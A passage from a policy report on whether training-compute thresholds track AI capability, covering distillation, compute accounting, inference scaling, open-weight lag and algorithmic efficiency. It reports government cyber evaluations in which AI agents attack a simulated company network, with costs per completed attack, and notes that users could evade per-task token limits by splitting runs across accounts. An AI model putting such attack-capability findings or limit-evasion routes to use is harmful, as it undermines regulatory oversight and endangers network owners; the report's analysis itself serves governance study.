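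A week later the researchers replaced Gemini's solutions with R1's and trained the model again on the same 1,000 questions. On AIME 2025, a newer exam, the score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, so the quality of the teacher mattered a lot. DeepSeek's own 32-billion-parameter student, trained on 800 times as many examples, scored 49.6%. R1 itself scored 70.0%.

Small differences in such scores mean little. DeepSeek reported that its 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, but the updated s1 results list the same model at 58.3%.

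All these scores date from early 2025. Anyone distilling a model in 2026 can use stronger base models and stronger teachers, and many open models have already been trained to reason. The survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes how LG trained ordinary conversation and explicit reasoning together in its EXAONE 4.0 models, one of which has only 1.2 billion parameters. Thomson's gain over Qwen3.5-397B in 2026 was much smaller than s1's, but Thomson started from a far stronger model. The two results come from different tests and different kinds of training, so they don't show that distillation has become less effective.

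### Whose compute counts

Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter student took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, but training its teacher took about 1,700 times as much. The student's total therefore depends almost entirely on whether a rule counts the teacher's training compute. Synthetic data raises the same problem. Epoch AI estimates that generating text for Microsoft's phi-4 with the stronger GPT-4o took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining phi-4.

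In May 2024, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, published guidance on counting compute. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, report that the guidance recommends counting only end-to-end training and leaving out repeated calculations and abandoned versions. They object that developers could then move much of a project's compute into categories that do not count. They would include all the compute a developer uses on a project, except for work done only to reduce risks to society.

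The table shows the three approaches applied to DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student model. It excludes the compute that went into the Qwen base model, which DeepSeek did not train.

| Step | FLOP | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the student | about 2 × 10^21 | counted | counted | counted |
| Generating the examples | about 1 to 4 × 10^21 | apparently not counted | counted if the examples stay private | counted |
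| Reasoning training of the teacher | about 3 × 10^22 to 10^23 | apparently not counted | not counted | counted |
| Pretraining the teacher's base model | about 3.3 × 10^24 | apparently not counted | not counted | counted |

The last entry depends on an exception proposed by Casper and colleagues, who would not count open models and data that a developer gets free from others, because their compute is often impossible to trace and anyone can already use them. But a developer could exploit this by publishing a half-finished model and then building on it, so they suggest that regulators might still count a developer's own recent releases, for example those from the previous six months. A six-month window would include V3, which DeepSeek released a month before R1.

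Casper and colleagues give V3 as an example of misleading accounting and conclude that its real cost was much higher than the reported figure of less than $6 million. DeepSeek used an R1 model to improve the released version of V3 but left the cost of that teacher model out of the figure. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's reasoning training at $294,000. If the version that taught V3 cost about the same, including it would add only about 5% to V3's reported cost. Failed experiments may be a bigger omission. In 2026 Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for less than half of the research and development compute at three AI companies, including MiniMax and Z.ai in China.

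Even the broadest of the three approaches leaves out the compute used to train a teacher model that belongs to another company. The s1 researchers would have to estimate the compute Gemini used to answer their questions, but not the compute Google used to train it. In 2026, developers accused competitors of distilling their models without permission, and a company that does this secretly is unlikely to report even the answers it collected.

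Counting the teacher's compute can also make a student look more capable than it is. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student had the same teacher as its 70-billion-parameter one, so nearly all of R1's 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP would count towards both models' totals. The broad count would not have triggered the European systemic-risk duties for R1's students. Pistillo and Villalobos warn about this case, in which the teacher is below the threshold.

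### Spreading abilities and creating new ones

A student that only imitates its teacher will usually remain somewhat behind, as R1's students did on AIME 2025. It is less clear how far behind they are in other work, because DeepSeek tested them on mathematics, science questions and programming but reported no results for factual recall, long practical tasks or tool use. A student could match its teacher on an exam and still fail at a project that takes several days.

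Distillation can still help produce a better model than the teacher. If a teacher solves a hard problem once in ten attempts, a developer can discard the nine failures and train the student only on the success. The developer can then use reinforcement learning to help the student find solutions the teacher never wrote. DeepSeek did something similar when it used R1-Zero's reasoning to start R1's training. It trained the six smaller models without reinforcement learning to test distillation alone, and says that adding reinforcement learning could improve them substantially.

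DeepSeek concludes that going beyond the best existing abilities may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. It is unclear how much distillation reduces the research companies need to do to catch up. Epoch AI reasoned that companies able to learn from the leaders should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their compute on final training runs. MiniMax's figures fitted that expectation, but Z.ai's did not.

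## Experiments on spending more compute at inference

The extent to which extra inference compute improves a model's answers depends largely on whether those answers can be checked and on how well the developer trained the model to keep making progress over a long task.

### Ways to use the extra compute

The simplest ways to spend more compute at inference are to let a reasoning model work for longer, as in s1, or to ask a question many times and keep the best answer. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 1% of the time therefore has a 63% chance of solving the problem within 100 attempts and a 99% chance within 500. More attempts don't help if p is zero. The user must also be able to recognise the right answer, for example by running tests on a program.

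Agents use compute in a third way. A program gives the model tools such as a command line, runs the commands the model chooses, and returns the results so that the model can choose its next step. If a command fails, the model can try something else, and a run can last hundreds of steps. When the record grows too long for the model to read at once, the model replaces the earlier part with a summary and continues. Token budgets for agents usually include everything the model reads at each step, so a run of 50 million tokens contains far less than 50 million tokens of new writing.

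### Early results with small models

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. They measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real faults in open-source software, an open DeepSeek model solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt.

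Making several attempts with a weaker model could also be cheaper than making one with a better model. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the faults and cost $10.80 for the whole set. One attempt per fault with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

However, coverage grew slowly. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) reanalysed the data without 34 faults whose tests gave inconsistent results. It estimated that the unsolved share is proportional to k^−0.12, where k is the number of attempts, so ten times as many attempts reduce that share by only about a quarter.

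The gains also depended on being able to tell which answers were correct. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of the problems in 100 attempts and to 98.4% in 10,000. But when Brown and colleagues picked one answer without knowing the solution, by majority vote or with a second model that scored the answers, the largest improvement over the same range of attempts was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Eight older models from the Pythia family solved no programming-contest problems even in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because they had seen little code in training.

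Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, asked when extra inference is a better use of compute than a bigger model. They fine-tuned one of Google's PaLM 2 models to revise its own answers and trained a second model to judge individual steps. They then compared this system, on 500 competition mathematics problems, with a model about 14 times larger that answered each problem once.

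For a fair comparison, both models had the same total compute for training and use. If the larger model has M times as many parameters, the smaller one can use M + 3(M − 1)/R times its normal inference compute, where R is the number of tokens generated in use divided by the number in pretraining. With M = 14 and light use (R = 0.16), the smaller model gets about 260 times its normal compute per answer. With heavy use (R = 22), it gets only about 16 times, because the compute saved in training is spread over many more answers.

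The small model generally did better on easy and medium questions or under light use, and the large model did better on hard questions or under heavy use. Extra inference compute helped very little on the hardest questions. Snell and colleagues classed a question as hard if the small model rarely answered it correctly in 2,048 attempts, and they did not count the compute used for those attempts.

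A later paper, *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), reports that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model could beat GPT-4o on reasoning tests if the method of using inference compute suited the model and the problem. It estimates that this reduces total compute, including pretraining, by a factor of 100 to 1,000. That is at least as large as the saving Pistillo and Villalobos estimated, but it comes from problems with definite answers.

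### Do the gains continue?

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, has since measured the effect of much larger budgets. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes AISI's tests with the security company Irregular, in which agents could use up to 50 million tokens on each hacking task. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models released before November 2025 gained less from the extra tokens, because they tended to lose track of their work or fail to recover from mistakes.

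Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. On the same curve, the user would have to pay for 1.25 billion tokens, another 25-fold increase, to gain the next 25 points.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, extended this work to other subjects. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, five times on each of two versions of every task. In one version the model learned whether each answer it submitted was right, and in the other it did not. The table shows the average gain from exceeding the budgets evaluators normally use. A curve counts as level if it rises by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase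 in tokens.

| Test | Usual limit, in tokens | Limit tested | Average gain, in points | Curve at the limit tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | level for the oldest models, mostly rising for newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | level for most models |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | rising for all six |
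| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | mixed |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | level for all six |

The gain on Terminal-Bench looks small because the limit rose by only a little over a third. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. In both versions, a task counted as solved if any submission was right, even if the model could not identify which one, so the scores are somewhat higher than a user would get without a way to check the answers.

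On AISI's hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues think that extra compute helps most where a model can search, test an idea and revise it. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether it was right and 9.3 when it was not. A hacker's agent gets this kind of feedback from the target, since an attack on a computer either works or fails. Somebody growing a virus may wait days for a result and, as the trial by Hong and colleagues suggested, may not recognise bad advice in the meantime. The cyber results are therefore a poor guide to how much extra inference compute would help with biological weapons.

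Newer models also depend less on starting over repeatedly. McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget among ten shorter runs and counted a problem as solved if any run succeeded. This raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, but on FrontierMath three of the newest models did worse than with a single long run.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) expresses the effect as a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is rough because, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the suite two months earlier was 12 hours, and the best models nearly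 always completed the long tasks even with the smaller budget.

Attackers may benefit more than defenders from extra inference compute. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested agents with larger budgets on offensive hacking challenges and on a defensive security test. More spending raised success on the offensive challenges but did not meaningfully improve results on the defensive test, where Claude Opus 4.8 reached the top score at a lower cost than some lower-scoring runs. One defensive test is not enough to establish that attackers benefit more.

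### Amplifying a model below the threshold

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, turns this into an argument against training thresholds. Earlier research suggested that ten times as much inference compute often improves performance as much as three to ten times as much pretraining. Ord takes a value within that range and offers a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

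effective training compute = pretraining compute + 0.7 × extra inference compute

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is below the systemic-risk threshold in Europe and the thresholds in the American state laws. Under the rule, with 10,000 times its normal inference compute, it might perform like a model trained with nearly 10^27 FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8), which is above all of these thresholds. At the low end of the range, the result would be 10^26 FLOP. Ord also thought that OpenAI's deep research system, based on its o3 model, might already outperform a system pretrained with 10^26 FLOP, even though it was below that figure.

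Ord acknowledged that many methods reach a plateau that no amount of inference can overcome, and that getting past it takes skilled research. Someone who gave a model of GPT-4's generation 100,000 times its normal compute might find that the model could not use most of it. But he added that laboratories were quickly learning to train models that could, and pointed to OpenAI's demonstration of o3 using 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

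AISI's simulated attack on a company network, The Last Ones, gives some evidence on both points. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. By July 2026 no model had completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, but a large token budget was not enough by itself. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that, with a limit of 100 million tokens, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan.

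The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and AISI jointly tested the newer open-weight model Kimi K3 on the same network. Within the same token limit, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. Since GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had the same token limit, the difference between their results must come mainly from the models and how their developers trained them.

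None of these tests checks Ord's example directly, because Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the training compute of their models. His exchange rate is also an average, and the true rate is zero on a task where a model has reached its plateau. But the training that moves the plateau need not take much compute, as with DeepSeek's R1, and every user benefits from it once the developer releases the trained weights.

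### One attack or millions of users

If the model in Ord's example has the Chinchilla balance of size and data, it has about 91 billion parameters. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens then takes 1.8 × 10^14 FLOP, and an answer that uses 10,000 times as much compute takes 1.8 × 10^18. At the rental price from Heim and Koessler, the second answer costs about $1.30, or $13 if the chips run at a tenth of full speed. Training a model with 10^27 FLOP would cost about $700 million.

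If a company offered the amplified version to 10 million people who each asked ten questions a day, it would need 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP every day. That is more than the total training compute that makes a developer subject to the American state laws. Even with the hardware running at full speed, the answers would cost about $130 million a day, compared with about $13,000 for ordinary answers.

Ord expects heavy inference to slow the spread of new abilities. A company that has just trained a model can use the same chips to run it, but if each task takes 100 times as much compute, it can do only 1% as many tasks at once. He also expects open-weight models to become less attractive and less dangerous, because users would have to pay for inference themselves. This limits harms that depend on repeating a task many times, such as millions of individually tailored frauds.

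The cost of inference does little to prevent a single break-in. AISI found that a 100-million-token run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro made less progress than the others. An attacker also pays for failed attempts, so Irregular suggests dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. If Kimi K3 succeeds once in ten attempts and a run costs the same as with GLM-5.2, a completed attack costs about $460. That figure is uncertain because one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%.

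A real attack would be harder than the simulation, in which the agent starts inside the network, nobody defends the network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. In a real attack, a failed attempt may alert the victim and make later attempts less likely to work, so an attacker cannot always succeed by trying again. CAISI concludes that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems if given initial access.

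Researchers disagree about whether the cost of ambitious tasks is rising. In a later essay, listed in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord suggests that the cost of running agents may be growing faster than the length of the tasks they can do. In a reply, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the best models' costs had not risen relative to those of a person doing the same work. With spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of task that models could complete still doubled about every three months. If Redwood is right, the expense Ord describes will prevent fewer and fewer attacks.

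### Why adding inference to the threshold fails

A legislator might respond by adding inference compute to the training total. The EU already counts the inference compute a provider uses to generate private training data, which the provider can add up before release because it does that work itself. But nobody knows at release how much compute users will later use to run the model.

The running total would also depend more on how much a model is used than on how dangerous it is. If the 70-billion-parameter model trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP served as a harmless homework assistant, giving 100 million answers of 1,000 tokens a day, it would reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about nine months, after generating about 26 trillion tokens. If a few criminals used the same model for a hacking attack that took 100 million tokens, they would add only 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/260,000 of the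 amount left before the threshold.

A limit on each task would at least be based on the size of a single run, but it could not distinguish an attack from ordinary work. Evaluators already allow up to 16 million tokens for one software task, so a limit of 10 million would affect programmers as well as hackers. Users could also evade it by stopping a run, saving the model's summary of its progress and continuing with another account or company. Ord's deeper objection is that such a limit would have to identify dangerous uses rather than dangerous objects, as the existing thresholds do. He instead suggests a lower training threshold for models trained to benefit from heavy inference.

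To enforce either rule, someone would have to monitor how models are used. Companies that host models could count tokens, though *Beyond Training* points out that monitoring individual queries intrudes on users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not. When a model's weights are open, there may be no hosting company to count tokens. TechInformed reports that Moonshot AI released Kimi K3's weights after the joint test, under a licence that lets others run the model on their own machines.

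The equipment could be inconspicuous. Eight A100 chips would need roughly 8 to 31 hours to process 100 million tokens with the 70-billion-parameter model if they ran at 5% to 20% of full speed, the range Epoch AI assumes for reinforcement learning. Someone who owned the machine would have no cloud computing bill for a regulator to inspect.

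## Released models compared by training compute and capability

If training compute were a good guide to capability, models above a threshold would usually be more capable than those below it. Epoch AI publishes data that allow a rough check of this. It estimates the training compute of many released models and scores them on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one scale. The original GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 126, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, scores 158.

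### Estimated compute and measured ability

The table lists leading models from January 2025 to April 2026. The confidence column gives Epoch AI's label for how sure it is of its data on each model.

| Model | Release | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | Position | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | open | 3.5 × 10^24 | confident | below 10^25 | 139.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Apr 2025 | open | 2.2 × 10^24 | likely | below 10^25 | 133.1 |
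| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Jul 2025 | open | 4.8 × 10^24 | likely | below 10^25 | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | open | 4.9 × 10^24 | confident | below 10^25 | 140.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Dec 2025 | open | 4.2 × 10^24 | likely | below 10^25 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | open | 5.8 × 10^24 | likely | below 10^25 | 148.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Apr 2026 | open | no estimate | – | unknown | 151.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Apr 2026 | open | 9.7 × 10^24 | likely | just below 10^25 | no score |
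| Grok 3 | Feb 2025 | closed | 3.5 × 10^26 | likely | above 10^26 | 139.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | closed | 3.3 × 10^25 | likely | above 10^25 | 142.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | closed | 3.8 × 10^26 | likely | above 10^26 | 137.7 |
| Grok 4 | Jul 2025 | closed | 5.0 × 10^26 | speculative | above 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | speculative | above 10^25 | 150.0 |
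| Qwen3-Max | Sep 2025 | closed | 1.5 × 10^25 | speculative | above 10^25 | 144.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | closed | no estimate | – | unknown | 155.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | closed | no estimate | – | unknown | 156.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | closed | no estimate | – | unknown | 158.2 |

Twelve of these models have both a compute estimate and a score, six above 10^25 FLOP and six below. When each model above the threshold is paired with each model below it, the model above has the higher score in 19 of the 36 pairs, compared with the 18 expected by chance.

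That result somewhat understates how well the threshold separates models by capability. The open models were released later on average, so their developers could use newer methods, and the strongest closed models have no compute estimate. If Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each took more than 10^25 FLOP, as seems likely, the model above the threshold is the more capable one in 37 of 54 pairs, which is better than chance but still leaves many errors.

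Release dates can't explain everything, however. DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 appeared within six weeks in early 2025, and GPT-4.5 took more than 100 times as much compute to train as R1. The two models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP scored lowest, but all four were within five points of one another, which is less than the uncertainty in the scores.

Training compute is a much better guide to capability within a single family, where one company uses similar data and methods for every size. The three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 took 1.2 × 10^24, 7.9 × 10^24 and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and scored 115.5, 125.5 and 129.1. But five months later Meta released Llama 3.3, which scored 127.5 with less than a fifth of the compute of the largest Llama 3.1 model.

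The European threshold can also cover a less capable model and miss a more capable one. The largest version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model released in July 2024, was trained with well over 10^25 FLOP, so it is presumed under the AI Act to pose systemic risk. Kimi K2.5, also open-weight, scores 19 points higher, but Epoch AI estimates that its training compute is below the threshold. It would be classed the same way only if the European Commission designated it individually.

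### How good the compute estimates are

Epoch AI usually has to work from incomplete information. For GLM-4, a Chinese model from 2024, it knew that the developer had used ten trillion tokens but not how many parameters the model had. It adopted an unsourced guess of 200 billion, which gives 6 × 200 billion × 10 trillion = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold. A guess of 160 billion would have given 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below it.

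DeepSeek-V4-Pro is even closer to the threshold, only 3% below it. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true total, so nobody can tell from Epoch AI's figure whether the model has crossed the threshold. Epoch AI also counts only pretraining and post-training compute, while the European total can include the compute used to generate synthetic data. If DeepSeek generated even a modest amount of private training data with other models, V4-Pro could be above the legal threshold. The figure for Llama 4 Maverick leaves out the compute for Behemoth, the teacher model from which Meta distilled Maverick.

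Epoch AI labels its estimate of GPT-5's training compute speculative. It is quite possible that the true total is about one and a half times as high, which would put GPT-5 above 10^26. The estimate is still surprisingly low, given that GPT-4.5 took almost six times as much compute and scored 12 points lower.

According to Transformer, OpenAI went back to a smaller pretraining run because researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance and because the company was short of chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 graphics chips at the start of 2025. Pretraining GPT-5 with 10^27 FLOP would have used around half of them for three months, while OpenAI also needed chips for ChatGPT and experiments. Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to exceed GPT-4.5's pretraining compute once enough data centres were ready, so the mismatch between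 compute and ability in 2025 may have been partly temporary.

### Anthropic's disclosure

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP. He gave no totals for individual models and did not say what he had counted.

If McCandlish's count matches the legal definitions, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below the general threshold in the laws of California, New York and Illinois. These models were among the strongest available. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 155.3 on Epoch AI's index, eight points more than Grok 4, the highest-scoring model that Epoch AI places above 10^26. His statement is probably the best evidence that the American threshold misses leading models as well as copies of them made with little compute. Anthropic as a company would not be exempt if even one of its models had crossed the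 threshold, which is possible because the statement covers only "most" of them.

The claim is plausible given what Anthropic had disclosed before. In early 2025, the company told a writer that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note reproduced in Willison (2025). It added that future models would be much bigger. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $23 million at the rental price from Heim and Koessler. If both this estimate and McCandlish's statement are right, most of the 2026 models used at most about three times as much compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

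The accounting method matters because several releases may share one pretraining run. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs* tested models with questions about dated events and found that Claude Opus 4.7 and the later Anthropic models it tested have about the same knowledge cutoff, in late December 2025. The article infers that they all come from the same training run, but calls this speculation. Under the state laws, the compute used in the original training run counts toward the total for every model built on it. A company that counted only the compute added for each release would report much smaller figures.

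Outsiders are unlikely to get the details soon. In November 2026 METR published a report on the pace of development at Anthropic, using internal data the company let it see. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes McCandlish, who says he leads much of Anthropic's safety work, defending the company's many redactions. He argued that revealing what drove the speedup would expose commercial secrets and might help others go faster. The same reasons could apply to compute totals, which would show competitors how efficiently Anthropic trains its models. Anthropic has also proposed a lower threshold, so it has an interest in the debate that the disclosure informs.

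### How far open models trail closed ones

The open-weight lag is the time between a capability appearing in the best closed model and appearing in an open-weight one. Researchers measure it by looking for the date when a closed model first reached an open model's score.

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that open models had lagged by an average of four months since January, equivalent to eight ECI points. In October 2025, it had reported an average lag of three months, or about seven points. These averages are based on a handful of releases, so a one-month difference is too small to show that open models are falling further behind.

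*How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), by a developer using the name yaroslavvb, found a similar lag on a different index, compiled by the company Artificial Analysis. In June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, which matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had reached 60. The lag can therefore be short even when the difference in ability is large, because it measures how long ago a closed model reached the open model's score, not how far the best closed models have advanced since.

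In July 2026, AISI reported a longer lag of four to seven months, but it measured only cyber capabilities. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months before it. On simulated networks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. In internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found lags of six to ten months.

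| Test | Reported | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index, Epoch AI | Oct 2025 | 3 months |
| General index, Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb | Jun 2026 | 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Short cyber tasks, AISI | Jul 2026 | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| Simulated networks, AISI | Jul 2026 | almost 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Furniture assembly from photographs, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* | Sep 2026 | about 7 months |
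| Cyber index, Epoch AI | Oct 2026 | 6–7 months for GLM-5.3 |

The two institutes' figures differ mainly because they measure different abilities. Epoch AI's general index averages many tests, so an open model's strength in mathematics can offset weak hacking skills. When Epoch AI measured cyber ability separately in October 2026, its result was at the upper end of AISI's range. Epoch AI also averages over several months of releases, while AISI compares individual open models with individual closed ones. AISI thinks its setup probably slightly underestimates the open models.

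The Decoder suggests that distillation may also help explain why Kimi K3 trails the leading American models so widely at developing exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw. In the joint tests, those models averaged 76.2% on a benchmark of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, while Kimi K3 failed at the hardest levels. A distilled model learns mostly from another model's answers, and developers of closed models try to block answers that help with exploits. That would fit the results, but nobody outside Moonshot AI knows how much of Kimi K3's training data came from other models.

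These lags may not hold for future models. In April 2026, the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded, and AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will match them. It regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Testing the best closed models can also give regulators a few months' warning of what anyone may soon be able to download, even if the open model that follows never reaches a compute threshold.

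### The hardware needed to run an open model

A user needs enough memory to hold the model's weights. The memory in gigabytes is roughly the number of parameters in billions times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. Developers often train with 16 bits per parameter, and users can compress the weights to 4 bits with some loss of quality. The table shows the memory needed for several open models, and that figure divided by the 80 gigabytes on an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip.

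| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits each | H100 chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 billion | about 14 GB | less than one |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 120 billion | about 60 GB | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | about 200 GB | 3 |
| Beam | 501 billion | about 250 GB | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | about 335 GB | 5 |

These are minimums, since long documents and several simultaneous users require more memory. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own training, five chips would cost $10 an hour, which a small company or a determined individual could afford.

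The smallest model in the table, Qwen 3.8 27B, can run without a data-centre chip, and Willison was running it on his laptop in November 2026. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year. For example, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter phi-4, released in December 2024, scores 131 on Epoch AI's index. The first GPT-4o, which OpenAI released seven months earlier, scores 129.

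Small models have improved partly because developers now train them on far more text. According to Epoch AI, training data per active parameter in open-weight models grew 3.1-fold each year from 2022 to 2025. A developer that uses its compute to train on more text instead of adding parameters gets a model that is easier for others to run.

Training compute is a poor guide to who can use a model. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, took twice as much training compute as DeepSeek-R1, but its compressed weights need about 35 gigabytes, a tenth of what R1's need. R1 uses a small share of its parameters for each token, but a machine running it has to store them all.

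### How efficiency wears down a fixed threshold

If better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a model to a given capability by a factor of g each year, a capability that once took C FLOP takes C / g^t FLOP after t years. The table starts from a model trained with exactly 10^25 FLOP.

| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 4.0 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 6.4 × 10^23 |
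| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

After a little over four years of threefold annual gains, a developer could reproduce the ability of a systemic-risk model with less than 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model. With sixfold annual gains, this would take about two years and seven months.

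The 2.5-fold rate corresponds to the nine-month doubling that Pistillo and colleagues cite. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of text prediction had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain each year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Informal estimates based on test scores, which also reflect gains from fine-tuning and reasoning training, are much higher, with one at about 60-fold a year.

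Epoch AI's data show that the estimates vary so much because they depend on which models are compared. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and scored 126. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B almost matched it in June 2024 with a seventh of the compute, which implies that the compute needed fell nearly fivefold a year. Phi-4 beat GPT-4 by five points in December 2024 with about 1/23 of the compute, which implies a fall of almost sixfold a year, but it was trained partly on text generated by GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3.2 nearly matched Grok 4 within five months with less than a hundredth of the compute, which would imply an absurdly fast rate. Grok 4 probably used its compute inefficiently, so most of that difference does not reflect progress made in those five months.

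Companies that follow the leaders also gain from the leaders' published ideas and model outputs. These catch-up gains are the ones that matter for a fixed threshold, because they determine how soon someone can reproduce an ability that regulators already know is dangerous.

METR's report on Anthropic suggests that progress could speed up. According to ETV Bharat, METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. This finding covers development as a whole, so algorithmic efficiency may not have been improving twice as fast.

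The largest training runs keep growing, which brings more models above a fixed threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26, which would keep the number of regulated models manageable. But as efficiency improves, the threshold would have to be lowered to keep covering the same level of ability. A legislator therefore cannot achieve both aims by changing the threshold, since one requires raising it and the other requires lowering it.

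### Hooker's argument and the reply to it

The best-known general case against compute thresholds is *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) by Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere. She argues that thresholds like those in the AI Act and the American executive order will probably fail to reduce risk, because the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly.

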